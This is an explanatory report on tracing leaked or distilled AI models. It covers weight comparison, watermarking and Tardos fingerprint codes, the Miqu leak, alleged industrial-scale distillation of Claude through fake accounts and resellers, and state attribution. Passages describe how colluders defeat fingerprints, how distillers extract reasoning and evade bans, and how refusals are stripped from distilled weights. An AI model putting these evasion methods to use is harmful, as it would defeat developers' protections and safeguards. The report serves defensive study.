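Further evidence comes from Shao and colleagues, who cite two studies suggesting that "a famous open-source MoE model", which they do not name, may have come from Qwen-2.5. One is HonestAGI's. The other searches for a transformation linking two models' weights and estimates how likely so close a link would be by chance. This is a better test than a correlation between short lists because it uses far more of the weights and provides an error rate.

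Huawei could probably settle whether its model was derived from Qwen by letting independent experts examine copies of the weights saved early in training. The earliest copies should look random and bear no relation to Qwen if Huawei trained the model from scratch, but should match Qwen more closely than the released version does if it started from Qwen.

### What a match proves

A strong match between two models' weights proves that the weights come from the same original training. Shao and colleagues count a model as derived whether or not its maker stole the weights. Alibaba's licence allowed Huawei to build on Qwen2.5-14B, for example, so if Huawei did, the complaint would be about credit and honesty.

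Most weight comparisons also give the same score in both directions, so they don't show which model came first. Either model may come from the other, or both may come from a third. For example, in January 2024 an anonymous user posted Miqu, a Mistral model, on Hugging Face. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said the company had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2. An investigator who compared Miqu only with Llama 2 would probably have found a match and could have taken it for one of Llama 2's many legitimate derivatives. To show that it was a leak, the investigator would have needed to compare it with Mistral's own weights.

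If a developer never released a model's weights, a match shows that a copy got out, but not whether somebody broke in, an employee took the files or a customer passed them on. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed the Miqu leak on an employee of a customer with early access. Mistral could not have identified that customer from the weights alone unless it had marked each customer's copy.

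The lack of a match does not rule out distillation, because a distilled model need not contain any of the original's weights.

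## Finding which copy leaked

A developer that gives a model to several customers can make each copy slightly different and record who received which. If a copy later turns up on a file-sharing site, the developer can use the difference to identify it and look up the recipient. Film studios have traced pirated preview copies this way.

### Marking each copy

The developer first gives each recipient a code, a string of zeros and ones. Ten bits allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different codes, enough for 1,000 recipients. But nearly every possible code then belongs to somebody. If the developer misreads a single bit, it will probably accuse the wrong recipient. If it tries to read a code from a model that never had one, the random result will match some recipient about 98 percent of the time. A longer code avoids both errors because most possible codes belong to nobody.

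The developer then has to put the code into the model without making it perform worse. *LineageMark* (Zhang, Xu and Zhu, 2026) describes a way to write the code into the weights. For each bit, a secret key selects a group of weights and gives each one a plus or minus sign. The developer slightly adjusts the weights until their sum, with those signs applied, is clearly positive for a 1 or clearly negative for a 0. Anyone with the key can later recalculate the sum and read the bit.

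Using many weights for each bit makes the mark durable. Suppose the developer nudges 10,000 weights by the same small amount, each in the direction of its secret sign. This moves the sum by 10,000 times that amount. Later training also changes the weights, but those changes are unrelated to the secret signs and mostly cancel out. Even if each change is ten times as large as a nudge, together they will typically move the sum by only a tenth as much as the nudges did. A 64-bit code written this way would use 640,000 weights, less than a millionth of a model with one trillion.

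Zhang and colleagues designed their method for a different purpose, to let several developers who adapt a model one after another each leave a mark in it. They report that the marks survived further training, rounding and pruning. A developer can also plant a different set of prompts and replies in each recipient's copy. An advantage of this approach is that the developer can check a suspicious model through an API.

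The register should list each copy's code, its recipient, the date and the file's hash. A developer that wants to use the register as evidence could also deposit a hash of the register with an outside party before any leak, to show that it has not changed any entries since.

Finally, the developer reads the code from the leaked model and compares it with the register. Suppose every recipient has a random 64-bit code, and the developer accuses someone only if at least 56 bits match. The chance that a given innocent recipient matches this well is:

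[C(64, 56) + C(64, 57) + … + C(64, 64)] ÷ 2⁶⁴ ≈ 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

C(64, 56) is the number of ways to choose 56 positions out of 64. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of accusing any innocent one is about 1 in 3.6 million, even though the test allows for up to eight misread bits.

### When recipients compare copies

This calculation assumes that the leaked model came from a single copy. If three recipients compare their copies, they can see every place where the copies differ. Three random codes agree at a quarter of their positions, so the recipients will find about 48 of the 64 bits and miss about 16. They can then build a new copy, choosing which version to use at each of those 48 positions.

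If they always choose the version that two of them have, each of the three will match the new code at about 48 positions, too few for an accusation. If the developer required only 48 matches, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient would be about 4 percent. The three can do even better by always choosing the version that only one of them has. Each then matches the new code at half of all positions on average, the same as an innocent recipient. A longer code of this kind doesn't help if the developer only counts matches.

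### Tardos codes

Codes that can withstand such groups already existed in the 1990s, but they were very long. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, reduced the length to roughly its square root and proved that nobody could improve on this by more than a constant factor. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, set out the procedure:

1. For each position in the code, choose a secret probability p, more often near 0 or 1 than in the middle.
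2. Give each recipient a 1 at that position with probability p, and otherwise a 0.
3. Read the code in the leaked copy. Wherever it has a 1, add √((1 − p) ÷ p) to the score of every recipient who also has a 1 there, and subtract √(p ÷ (1 − p)) from the score of everyone who has a 0.
4. Accuse every recipient whose score is above a fixed threshold.

If p is 0.1, for example, a recipient with a 1 gains 3 points and one with a 0 loses a third of a point. An innocent recipient has a 1 there a tenth of the time, so their score changes on average by 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × ⅓ = 0. A recipient gains many more points for sharing a rare 1 with the leaked copy than for sharing a common one.

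The colluders cannot avoid gaining points. Where all three copies have a 1, they see no difference and leave the 1 in place, so each of them scores. Where the copies differ, they can choose which value to use, but they don't know the probabilities, and their choices barely change their combined score on average.

For up to c colluders and a chance ε (epsilon) of accusing a given innocent recipient, the original length and threshold are:

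length = 100 × c² × k

threshold = 20 × c × k

Here k is the natural logarithm of 1/ε, rounded up. Blayer and Tassa give 100 and 20 as Tardos' own constants. For three colluders and an ε of one in a million, the logarithm is 13.8, so k is 14. The code needs 100 × 9 × 14 = 12,600 bits, and the threshold is 840 points. An innocent recipient's score will typically be within about 110 points of zero, while the three colluders will average nearly 1,400 points each. The chance that all three escape accusation is below 1 in 30,000.

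The one-in-a-million figure applies to each innocent recipient separately. With 1,000 recipients, the chance of accusing at least one innocent recipient could be as high as 1 in 1,000. To reduce that to one in a million, the developer would need 18,900 bits. Larger groups of colluders require more bits, and ten colluders would require 140,000 at the original error rate. If more people collude than the developer planned for, they may all escape identification, but the limit on the chance of accusing an innocent recipient still holds.

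Tardos chose his constants to make the proof work, and they make the code longer than it needs to be. Blayer and Tassa proved that a code about four times shorter is enough, and in their simulations one at least 16 times shorter usually was too. That would reduce the 12,600 bits to about 3,150 or 800. They also suggest accepting a higher chance of missing the culprits, because pirates tend to repeat their actions and will eventually be caught. This works better for films than for models, since someone who has leaked a model's weights has no need to leak them again.

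Even 12,600 bits would fit easily into a large model. At 10,000 weights per bit, they would take up about 0.01 percent of a model with one trillion weights. It is less safe to assume that colluders will leave a mark alone if they can't see it. People who have a model's weights can retrain or round off all of them, which may damage marks they never found.

### How many fingerprints a language model can hold

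Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, planted 24,576 pairs of prompts and replies in a Llama model with 8 billion weights without significantly lowering its test scores. Earlier schemes managed a few hundred at most, except those that used strings of random tokens, which a host could easily filter out.

The improvement came mainly from choosing replies that were unusual but still sensible. For each prompt, Nasery and colleagues ranked the possible next tokens by probability, skipped the most likely ones until their combined probability reached 80 percent, and picked one of the next three at random. Such a reply is already plausible under the model, so learning it takes less retraining than learning a random word.

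Many of these fingerprints also survived further training on a public set of instructions. The survival rate was 77 percent when the model had 1,024 fingerprints and over 60 percent when it had 8,192.

To trace colluders, Nasery and colleagues gave each copy a 24.3 percent chance of receiving each fingerprint. The owner sends all the fingerprint prompts to the suspicious model. Each time the model gives a planted reply, every recipient whose copy has that fingerprint gets a point. The owner then accuses the recipient with the most points.

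They tested this for 2,048 recipients, three of whom pooled their copies and compared the answers before replying. With more than 2,048 fingerprints, or about 500 per copy, the owner almost always identified one of the three. The table gives the average scores expected with 2,048 fingerprints if none had been lost.

| What the three colluders do | Planted replies that still appear | Each colluder's score | An innocent recipient's score |
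|---|---|---|---|
| Give the answer most of their copies produce | 304 | 212 | 74 |
| Give the answer fewest of their copies produce | 885 | 315 | 215 |
| Refuse to answer when their copies disagree | 29 | 29 | 7 |

Of these three strategies, choosing the rarest answer hides the colluders best, because an innocent recipient then scores about two thirds as much as a colluder. But an innocent recipient's score typically varies by only about 13 points, so a gap of 100 points is still easy to see.

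Larger groups are much harder to trace. The number of fingerprints that Nasery and colleagues prove sufficient is about 25 times larger for four colluders than for three, and about 770 times larger for five. They don't expect this to matter much in practice, because five colluders would have to run five models to answer each request. But colluders could also average the weights of their copies into a single model, which takes no more computing power to run than one copy and may weaken the fingerprints.

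It is also unclear what happens when colluders retrain the result, a combination that Nasery and colleagues leave for future work. A rough calculation suggests that retraining could help the colluders escape accusation. The owner could use fingerprints to write the 12,600-bit Tardos code, planting one for each 1, or about 6,300 per copy. If only 60 percent of the fingerprints survived retraining, the three colluders' average score would fall from nearly 1,400 to about 830, just under the 840 needed for an accusation. Innocent recipients would be no more likely to be accused.

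The evidence on marks in the weights has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues considered attackers who retrain a model, prune it, round off its weights or mark it again, but not recipients who compare their copies.

### The Miqu leak

The best-known leak of a marked model is Miqu. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4*, a user called Miqu Dev posted the model on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b on or about 28 January 2024, and somebody linked to it on 4chan the same day. In *miqu-1-70b*, the uploader, miqudev, offered three versions of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 gigabytes, or roughly three, five and six bits per weight. The uploader specified Mistral's prompt format on the model's page, *miqu 70b*, but did not say where the model came from.

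Users quickly suspected that the model came from Mistral. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, wondered whether "miqu" stood for "MIstral QUantized". A user quoted in Dataconomy's *Mistral Medium leak reveals Miqu 70b* (2024) compared the model with Mistral-Medium, a closed model available through another company's website, and found that the two phrased their answers identically, even in Russian. The user thought a prankster might have trained a model on well-known puzzles, but was unlikely to have gone to the trouble of matching the phrasing too. The model also equalled or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model at the time, in most early tests, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*.

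Other evidence pointed to Meta. A user in a Hugging Face *Discussion Thread* ran a converted copy with Llama 2's software for splitting text into tokens, and printed the model's layout, which had 80 layers in Llama's format. AI News' *RWKV "Eagle" v5* (2024), a summary of online discussions, reported that people disagreed about whether the model was a leaked Mistral model or a retrained Llama 2, and that nobody had proved whether it was a leak or a distillation.

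On 31 January, Mistral's chief executive, Mensch, wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old Mistral model. He described the leaked version as "quantised (and watermarked)". Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The identical phrasing had therefore correctly shown that the leaked model was related to Mistral's, but not that it was the current Mistral-Medium.

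Mensch proposed an edit titled "Might consider attribution" to the uploader's page rather than asking for the files to be removed. Removal would probably have achieved little. When somebody asked for it in a thread called *Ethical issue(s)*, one user promised to upload the files again and another said they were already sharing them by torrent. Users also built new models from the leaked weights, such as *miqu 1 103b GGUF*, which stacks three overlapping stretches of Miqu's layers to make a larger model. Since that model still includes every original layer, a mark in the weights might well have survived in it.

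Mensch's statement did not explain how the watermark worked, whether each customer's copy had a different one, or how likely a false match was, so readers have little basis for judging it. He also did not name the customer or the employee. In *Might consider attribution*, the discussion under his edit, one user asked whether the leaker had removed the watermark by quantizing the model. Another replied that Mistral had originally shared a quantized version with its partners. The thread contains no visible answer from Mistral.

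Mensch did not say that Mistral had used the watermark to identify the customer. Mistral had only a few customers and could have asked each of them, or the customer could have come forward. The mark also could not have shown that an employee was responsible, so Mistral presumably learned that from the customer or from an admission. The case is good evidence that developers were marking copies by early 2024, but weak evidence that the marks work. Still, Mistral could say within days where the leak came from, whereas Meta never publicly identified the source of the LLaMA leak.

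### Access logs, checksums and file dates

An access log records which account opened a file, when, and usually from which machine. Suppose a mark leads to a company where 30 people could open the model. If the log shows that six of them did so in the months before the leak, and that one account then sent 49 gigabytes to an outside address, the company can investigate that account first. But an intruder who controls the server may be able to delete or change the entries. Companies can make this harder by sending each entry to a separate system as soon as it is written.

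A checksum is a hash used to check that two files are identical. If the register lists a different hash for each marked copy, an exact match identifies the copy in minutes without anyone having to read the code. A mismatch doesn't rule a copy out, since the leaker may simply have converted the file. Checksums can also narrow the search when copies have no marks. If a developer gives customers only a four-bit version and keeps the full version private, a leaked file that exactly matches the four-bit version probably came from a customer or from whoever prepared the files for customers.

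The date stored with a file is weak evidence, because anyone can change it and copying often resets it. The training and upload dates are better evidence, because the thief must have taken the weights after the developer finished training that version and before they appeared online. Mensch said the main training of the leaked model ended on 27 September 2023, the day Mistral released Mistral 7B. Miqu appeared about four months later, so anyone checking access logs would have had to search only those months.

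### From a copy to a person

The mark shows which customer's copy leaked, but it doesn't identify the person responsible. Suppose intruders cause one in five leaks from customers and staff cause the rest. Even if the developer reads the mark perfectly, there is still a 20 percent chance that nobody at the customer meant to leak the model. A longer code cannot reduce that uncertainty, but the customer's logs might.

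The developer's staff could also have leaked the marked copy, because they made it and may have kept it. Someone with the unmarked weights and the secret key could even make a new copy with an innocent customer's mark. A developer can reduce these risks by deleting its marked copy after delivery and by keeping the key away from the people who handle the weights.

A developer can narrow the search further by giving each team or server at a customer a separately marked copy. But an intruder who breaks into that one company can then steal several copies and compare them. In a Tardos code, one thief with three copies counts as three colluders, so the developer has to plan for the number of copies one thief could reach.

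Marks don't help if the thief takes the developer's unmarked original. The developer could also mark the copies on its own training and research servers, but it has to keep an unmarked version to make new marked copies, and it has to rely on access logs to trace a leak of that version.

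## Telling distillation from theft, and naming who did it

A rival model can resemble a closed one even if nobody has leaked the closed model's weights. Its developer may have trained it on the closed model's answers, which is called distillation. Both developers may have trained on the same web pages, or the rival's service may be secretly passing questions to the closed model. In 2026 Anthropic and three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on a huge scale. They described how they traced the traffic but did not publish the raw records, and outsiders still can't tell how much the companies' models gained.

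### Why similar answers prove little

Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026. Within hours, some users who asked it in Chinese to identify itself got the reply that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, and a Chinese commentator claimed that Anthropic had distilled Qwen. Kilo, a coding software company, thought it more likely that Claude had picked up such statements from its training data and that the answer depended on how people phrased the question. Some users may also have gone through resellers that sent their questions to another model.

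People post enormous numbers of chatbot answers online, so a developer that trains on recent web pages also trains on other companies' models, whether or not it wants to. Two models can pick up the same phrases, mistakes and even names this way. How much a resemblance should change an investigator's mind depends on how often it also turns up in models that nobody distilled:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the resemblance with distillation ÷ chance of it without)

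As a hypothetical example, suppose an investigator starts by giving a model a 50 percent chance of having been distilled from Claude. Suppose also that 60 percent of models distilled from Claude sometimes call themselves Claude, as do 30 percent of other models. If the model calls itself Claude, the chance that it was distilled from Claude rises to 67 percent.

The answers may also come from Claude itself. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) describes a threat report in which Anthropic accused Moonshot of secretly forwarding about 300,000 requests from Kimi's customers to Claude in ten days. Anthropic said DeepSeek had done the same with requests from people who used its models through Claude Code and similar tools, which it recognised by certain strings of text. Anyone who tested "Kimi" or "DeepSeek" through such a connection would have found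 a perfect match with Claude, regardless of those models' weights.

Resellers cause the opposite problem when they pass off a weaker model as a famous one. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that when researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, bought access to "Gemini-2.5" through a proxy, the model scored 37 percent on a test of medical questions, compared with 83.82 percent through Google's API. A careful comparison would therefore run the downloaded weights on the investigator's own machine and get the closed model's answers directly from its developer.

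### Evidence that separates the explanations

| Evidence | Copied weights | Training on the answers | Shared web data | Forwarded requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two sets of weights match | Yes, in most cases | No | No | No |
| The two services phrase things alike | Yes | Often | Sometimes | Yes |
| The rival's downloaded weights also phrase things alike | Yes | Often | Sometimes | No |
| The closed model's developer logged mass collection of answers | Not needed | Usually, unless the rival bought the answers | No | Yes |
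| The rival model reproduces a mark planted in those answers | No | Often | Only if somebody posted the answers | While the forwarding continues |

Comparing weights is the best way to detect a direct copy, but a distilled model normally has weights of its own. A thief could also distill a stolen model by running it privately, collecting as many answers as they liked, and training a different model on them. The new model's weights would not match the stolen ones, and the victim's API logs would contain no record of the queries, so finding nothing in either check doesn't rule out theft.

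A developer can get positive evidence of distillation by marking its model's answers. It makes the model slightly prefer certain words, chosen with a secret key, and a rival's model trained on enough of that text picks up the same preference. Tom Sander, Pierre Fernandez and colleagues showed in 2024 that they could detect this preference with a false-alarm probability below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5 percent of the training text carried the mark. If the developer used a different key for each suspicious account, it could also tell which account had received the answers used in training. But the account's owner might have sold those answers to the rival, directly or through someone else.

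### What Anthropic and the US agencies alleged

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts* that Anthropic told two senior US senators in June that Alibaba was responsible for another 28.8 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was accusing seven companies.

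On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that named six companies. It covered Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok as well as Claude. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory lists the American models each company targeted and the abilities it sought.

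| Company | Anthropic, February | Anthropic, September | In the US advisory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July | Yes |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July | Yes |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July | Yes |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Resold access to Claude and GPT models through a front company | Yes |
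| Z.ai | Not named | Over 3.4 million, June and July | Yes |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Replayed sessions from its own model, MiMo | No |
| SenseTime | Not named | Bought other people's saved conversations with Claude | No |
| StepFun | Not named | Not named | Yes |

Anthropic's two totals for Alibaba imply different daily averages. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) dates the 28.8 million exchanges to between 22 April and 5 June, an average of 640,000 a day. The later total averages about 1.6 million a day. Both can be right if the traffic grew quickly after 5 June, and Anthropic reported a peak of almost 3 million a day. Anthropic may also have found traffic it had missed earlier.

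Many of the requests were designed to extract Claude's reasoning, because a model learns more from a record of how a strong model works through a problem than from the answer alone. Infobae reports that Alibaba added a fixed instruction to every request to make Claude write out its reasoning first. According to the February report, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which produces scores for reinforcement learning.

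### How accounts led to companies

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers, which Chinese developers call "transfer stations". The resellers run thousands of accounts and replace the ones that Anthropic bans. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Xakep (2026), a Russian security magazine, reports that the operators use invented identities, stolen API keys, and fake or stolen bank cards.

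A single account in a distillation campaign may look ordinary. Moonshot's 300,000 forwarded requests came from 5,380 accounts over ten days, or fewer than six per account per day. Z.ai's activity was more conspicuous, with 770,609 exchanges from 273 accounts in ten days, or about 280 per account per day. To find a campaign like Moonshot's, Anthropic has to notice that thousands of low-volume accounts are connected.

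In DeepSeek's case, the accounts shared payment methods, sent similar requests and were active at coordinated times. This suggests one operator ran them, but it could have been a reseller with many customers. To identify the company behind the accounts, Anthropic used request metadata, the technical information sent with each request. It said the metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and, in Moonshot's case, matched the public profiles of senior staff.

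Anthropic attributed one campaign to MiniMax using metadata and signs in the network infrastructure, then checked the timing against MiniMax's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

| Sign | What it suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts share a payment method | One operator controls them | A reseller pays for many customers |
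| Requests come from the same network address | They passed through the same server | Unrelated customers use that proxy |
| Accounts are active in a coordinated pattern | One program manages them | A reseller spreads its customers' requests |
| Metadata match an employee | Somebody at the company took part | The employee acted privately, or somebody used their details |
| Activity fits a product schedule | The company had a use for the answers | Coincidence, since the schedule was public |

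Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three February attributions, partly because in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. Several signs together are stronger evidence than one, but these signs aren't independent, since a busy reseller could account for the shared payments, addresses and timing. The metadata about named employees is therefore the most important evidence, and outsiders can't examine it.

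Even perfect logs don't show what a company did with a model's answers. Tens of thousands of near-identical prompts about one narrow skill are hard to explain except as an attempt to collect training data, but other requests are more ambiguous. Anthropic said Alibaba had also used Claude to build internal training infrastructure and research model design, so some of the 151 million exchanges may have been ordinary engineering help.

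The trade in saved conversations makes attribution even harder. Tom's Hardware reports that transfer stations keep their prices low partly by selling customers' prompts and answers as training data. A company such as SenseTime could therefore train on Claude's answers without sending Claude any requests. Martindale (2026) says in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that these purchases are harder to stop than direct collection.

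### What the US said about the Chinese government

The advisory says the companies ran their campaigns "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this means awareness, not direction. According to SecureWorld, the agencies offered the government's awareness as an inference and presented no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated the campaigns.

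Press accounts have not always distinguished actors based in China from those backed by the Chinese state, though a company based in China may be acting only for its own profit. In April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) first describes the culprits as "China-backed", then says the memo accused mostly "China-based" actors. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* attributes the campaign to China itself.

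On 8 June China's Ministry of State Security warned the public that some transfer stations had weak security, leaked users' private information or resold their data, according to a translation in the newsletter Sinocism. The ministry evidently knew about the resale market, but its warning was about the risks to users and doesn't show that it knew which companies were collecting training data.

One detail in Anthropic's September report is weak evidence against state direction. According to Xakep, Moonshot forwarded to Claude a request from an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, and the request included internal code and several organisations' secrets. A government directing the operation would presumably have tried to prevent that, though governments often fail to control their own projects. The detail doesn't show whether officials knew about the campaigns in general, and whether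 such knowledge would make China legally responsible is a separate question.

### Denials, and the case that distillation is ordinary

GMA News reported that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's April accusations baseless, and TechRadar quoted the embassy as saying that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. After the advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

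DeepSeek had earlier denied a narrower accusation. According to a news report reposted on longform.social, it said it had collected training data by crawling the web and had not "intentionally" used synthetic data from OpenAI. The denial could be true even if the data contained many ChatGPT answers, because people post them online. It doesn't cover Claude or anything DeepSeek did later.

The February report gives totals and describes methods, but contains no logs, account lists or network addresses that an outsider could check. Anthropic said it had shared technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. Publishing them would show distillers what to change and might expose customers' data. But without an independent review, readers have to take the attributions largely on trust.

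Anthropic also has an interest in making these accusations, since it competes with the companies it accused and used the February report to argue for US export controls on chips, which it has long supported. But other American developers made similar complaints. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, and according to Uren, Google also reported coordinated campaigns that month.

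The three agencies' advisory adds less independent support than it might seem to, because several of its details also appear in Anthropic's February report, including MiniMax's switch within 24 hours and the prompts asking Claude to imagine its reasoning. The agencies may have confirmed these details themselves or taken them from Anthropic. Their claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok must have come from other sources.

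Some critics object more to the outrage over distillation than to the factual claims. Anthropic acknowledges that distillation is a common and legitimate way for developers to make smaller versions of their own models. Fortune (2026) raises the question of where fraud ends and industry practice begins, and notes that Anthropic itself agreed to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. CyberScoop also mentions lawsuits against American developers over their training data.

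These comparisons affect how much sympathy American developers deserve, but not whether the campaigns took place. Using fake identities and stolen cards is also fraud, whatever the buyer does with the model's answers. The argument is stronger for someone who pays for an account in their own name and trains a model on the answers, since that may only break a contract.

### From a closed model to downloadable weights

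Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all publish weights. If the accusations are right, some of Claude's abilities have already reached criminals in three steps. A company collects a closed model's answers, trains its own model on them, and releases that model for anyone to download. The criminals don't need to deal with Anthropic, evade its monitoring or know that the company distilled anything.

SecureWorld reports that, according to the advisory, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable 5. That data could have affected only the end of K3's training, because Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 is dated 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 in July. A company with a nearly finished model may therefore be able to transfer part of a new closed model's abilities to it within weeks.

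Anthropic warned that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. The distiller chooses which answers to train on and can discard the refusals. The distiller can also train the new model to refuse, but users can remove those refusals once the weights are public.

Distillation transfers some abilities better than others. If a closed model refuses to discuss making a weapon, its answers can't teach another model much about it. The February campaigns focused on reasoning, programming and tool use, which commercial customers want. An agent that breaks into a company's network needs the same abilities, so distillation can spread cyber risk even if nobody asks the closed model about hacking.

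### How much of the ability came from distillation

Anthropic says the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models. The advisory goes further and calls distillation the core of their strategy. Neither claim comes with a measurement, which would require training the same model twice:

gain from distillation = score with the closed model's answers − score without them

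Only the developers could run this test on their own models, but smaller experiments show that the gain can be large. For its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on about 800,000 samples, most of them produced with R1. The resulting model scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition, compared with 47.0 percent when DeepSeek instead trained the same base model by reinforcement learning. The 1,000 worked examples that helped raise s1-32B's science score contained reasoning from Google's Gemini.

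These experiments started with a capable model already trained on trillions of tokens of text. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 151 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4. That is a huge amount for the later stages of training, but too little to replace the first stage. A company still needs the chips, engineers and data to build a good model before distillation can improve it this much.

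The release dates also limit how much distillation can explain. SecureWorld says the advisory links DeepSeek's campaign to V3 and R1, released in December 2024 and January 2025. But nearly all the American models it lists as targets came out later, starting with Claude 3.7 in February 2025. Of the listed models, only the GPT-4 variants could have contributed to the original V3 and R1, although the others could have helped with later updates.

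The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. DeepSeek's report had said that the figure covered only the final training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. It was therefore not the full cost of developing V3, whether or not DeepSeek used distilled data.

GLM-5.3's hacking ability probably did not come mainly from copying Claude. It built working browser exploits almost as often as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had given only selected companies access to Mythos, so Z.ai would have had trouble collecting many of its answers. Infobae reports that Z.ai tried to extract cyber abilities from Fable, gave up because the defences were too strong, and turned to the older Opus 4.6. Z.ai also had GLM-5.3 practise finding flaws, though Claude's answers may have helped with that by making it better at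 programming.

Nobody can say how much of what Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 can do comes from distillation. It probably helped most with reasoning, programming and long tasks, and much less with the general knowledge the models gained earlier in training. Anthropic's countermeasures may provide better evidence. According to Xakep, Claude now reveals less of its reasoning, so open-weight models should start falling further behind if distillation was essential. A wider gap could also have other causes, such as a chip shortage, but if the gap stays at about four months, it will be harder to argue that these companies' progress depends mainly on distillation.

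## Deciding whether a state or a private party was behind a leak

When a dangerous model turns up outside its developer's control, governments usually want to know whether another state is to blame. To find out, investigators need to separate whose model it was from who caused it to spread, because a junior employee can leak a secret government model and a foreign intelligence service can steal a company's chatbot.

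### Whose model it was

A company's model is usually easier to identify than a government's, because the company sells access to it and can compare a leaked copy with its own weights. A government may not have acknowledged that its model exists, and may refuse to confirm that a leaked copy is genuine. Investigators then need other evidence linking the copy to the government. In 2016, journalists at The Intercept linked leaked hacking tools to the US National Security Agency (NSA) through a 16-character tracking code. The code appeared both in the tools and in an unpublished NSA manual that the former contractor Edward Snowden had given to reporters.

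Government and company models also overlap. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's leading research institute, had built a military chatbot from one of Meta's Llama models. If that chatbot leaked, its weights would match Llama's, and an investigator might not realise it had come from a military programme. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, so a copy of a commercial model could leak from a government site.

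### From a machine to a sponsor

Investigators usually start with a machine, such as the server that received the stolen files, and try to work towards whoever ordered the theft.

| Step | Typical evidence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Network addresses, access logs | The attacker rented the server or took over somebody else's |
| Person | Nicknames, email addresses, photographs | Several people share an account, or somebody stole it |
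| Organisation | An employer, an office, shared tools | The person acted privately, or the group bought its tools |
| Sponsor | Orders, payments, intercepted messages | The state only tolerated the theft, or bought the files afterwards |

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) describes a case in which investigators traced a nickname to a state. Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, found the nickname "cpyy" in a series of coordinated break-ins. Registration data linked it to a man called Chen Ping, who had posted photographs online, some of them in a folder called "office". Details in the photographs, such as military hats and nearby buildings, led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Because the unit was part of the state, Hartley did not need separate evidence of a sponsor. If Chen had worked for a private company, investigators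 would still have had to find out who its customer was.

Rid and Buchanan find this evidence convincing, but report that two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical about research into online identities. They also warn that uncertainty tends to grow with each step. Log files can show how an intruder got in, but rarely the intruder's motive.

What was stolen may help identify who was behind a leak. According to Rid and Buchanan, stolen credit card details suggest criminals, product designs suggest competitors, and military plans suggest an intelligence agency. Model weights are less informative because all three might want them. How much the thief knew may be a better clue. If an intruder went straight to the final version of a model on an obscure internal server, investigators should take the possibility of an insider more seriously. Rid and Buchanan recommend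 never ruling out an insider at the start.

Many of the usual clues are easy to fake. When US prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, part of their evidence was that the officers' programs checked for instructions only during business hours in Shanghai, with a break for lunch. An attacker elsewhere could keep the same hours, or put words from another language in the code. AI agents make these clues even less reliable, because they can work at any hour and write in almost any language.

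To identify a sponsor, investigators often need sources that only a government has. In 1998 US authorities discovered that hackers were taking files from the Pentagon, NASA and several universities. Besides the computer evidence, investigators used intercepted communications and informants, and they checked old aerial images for signs that new communications equipment had been added to suspected buildings. They eventually attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. A company such as Mistral could not have gathered this evidence, so it may be able to identify the group that stole from it but not the group's backers.

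### Later criticism of Rid and Buchanan

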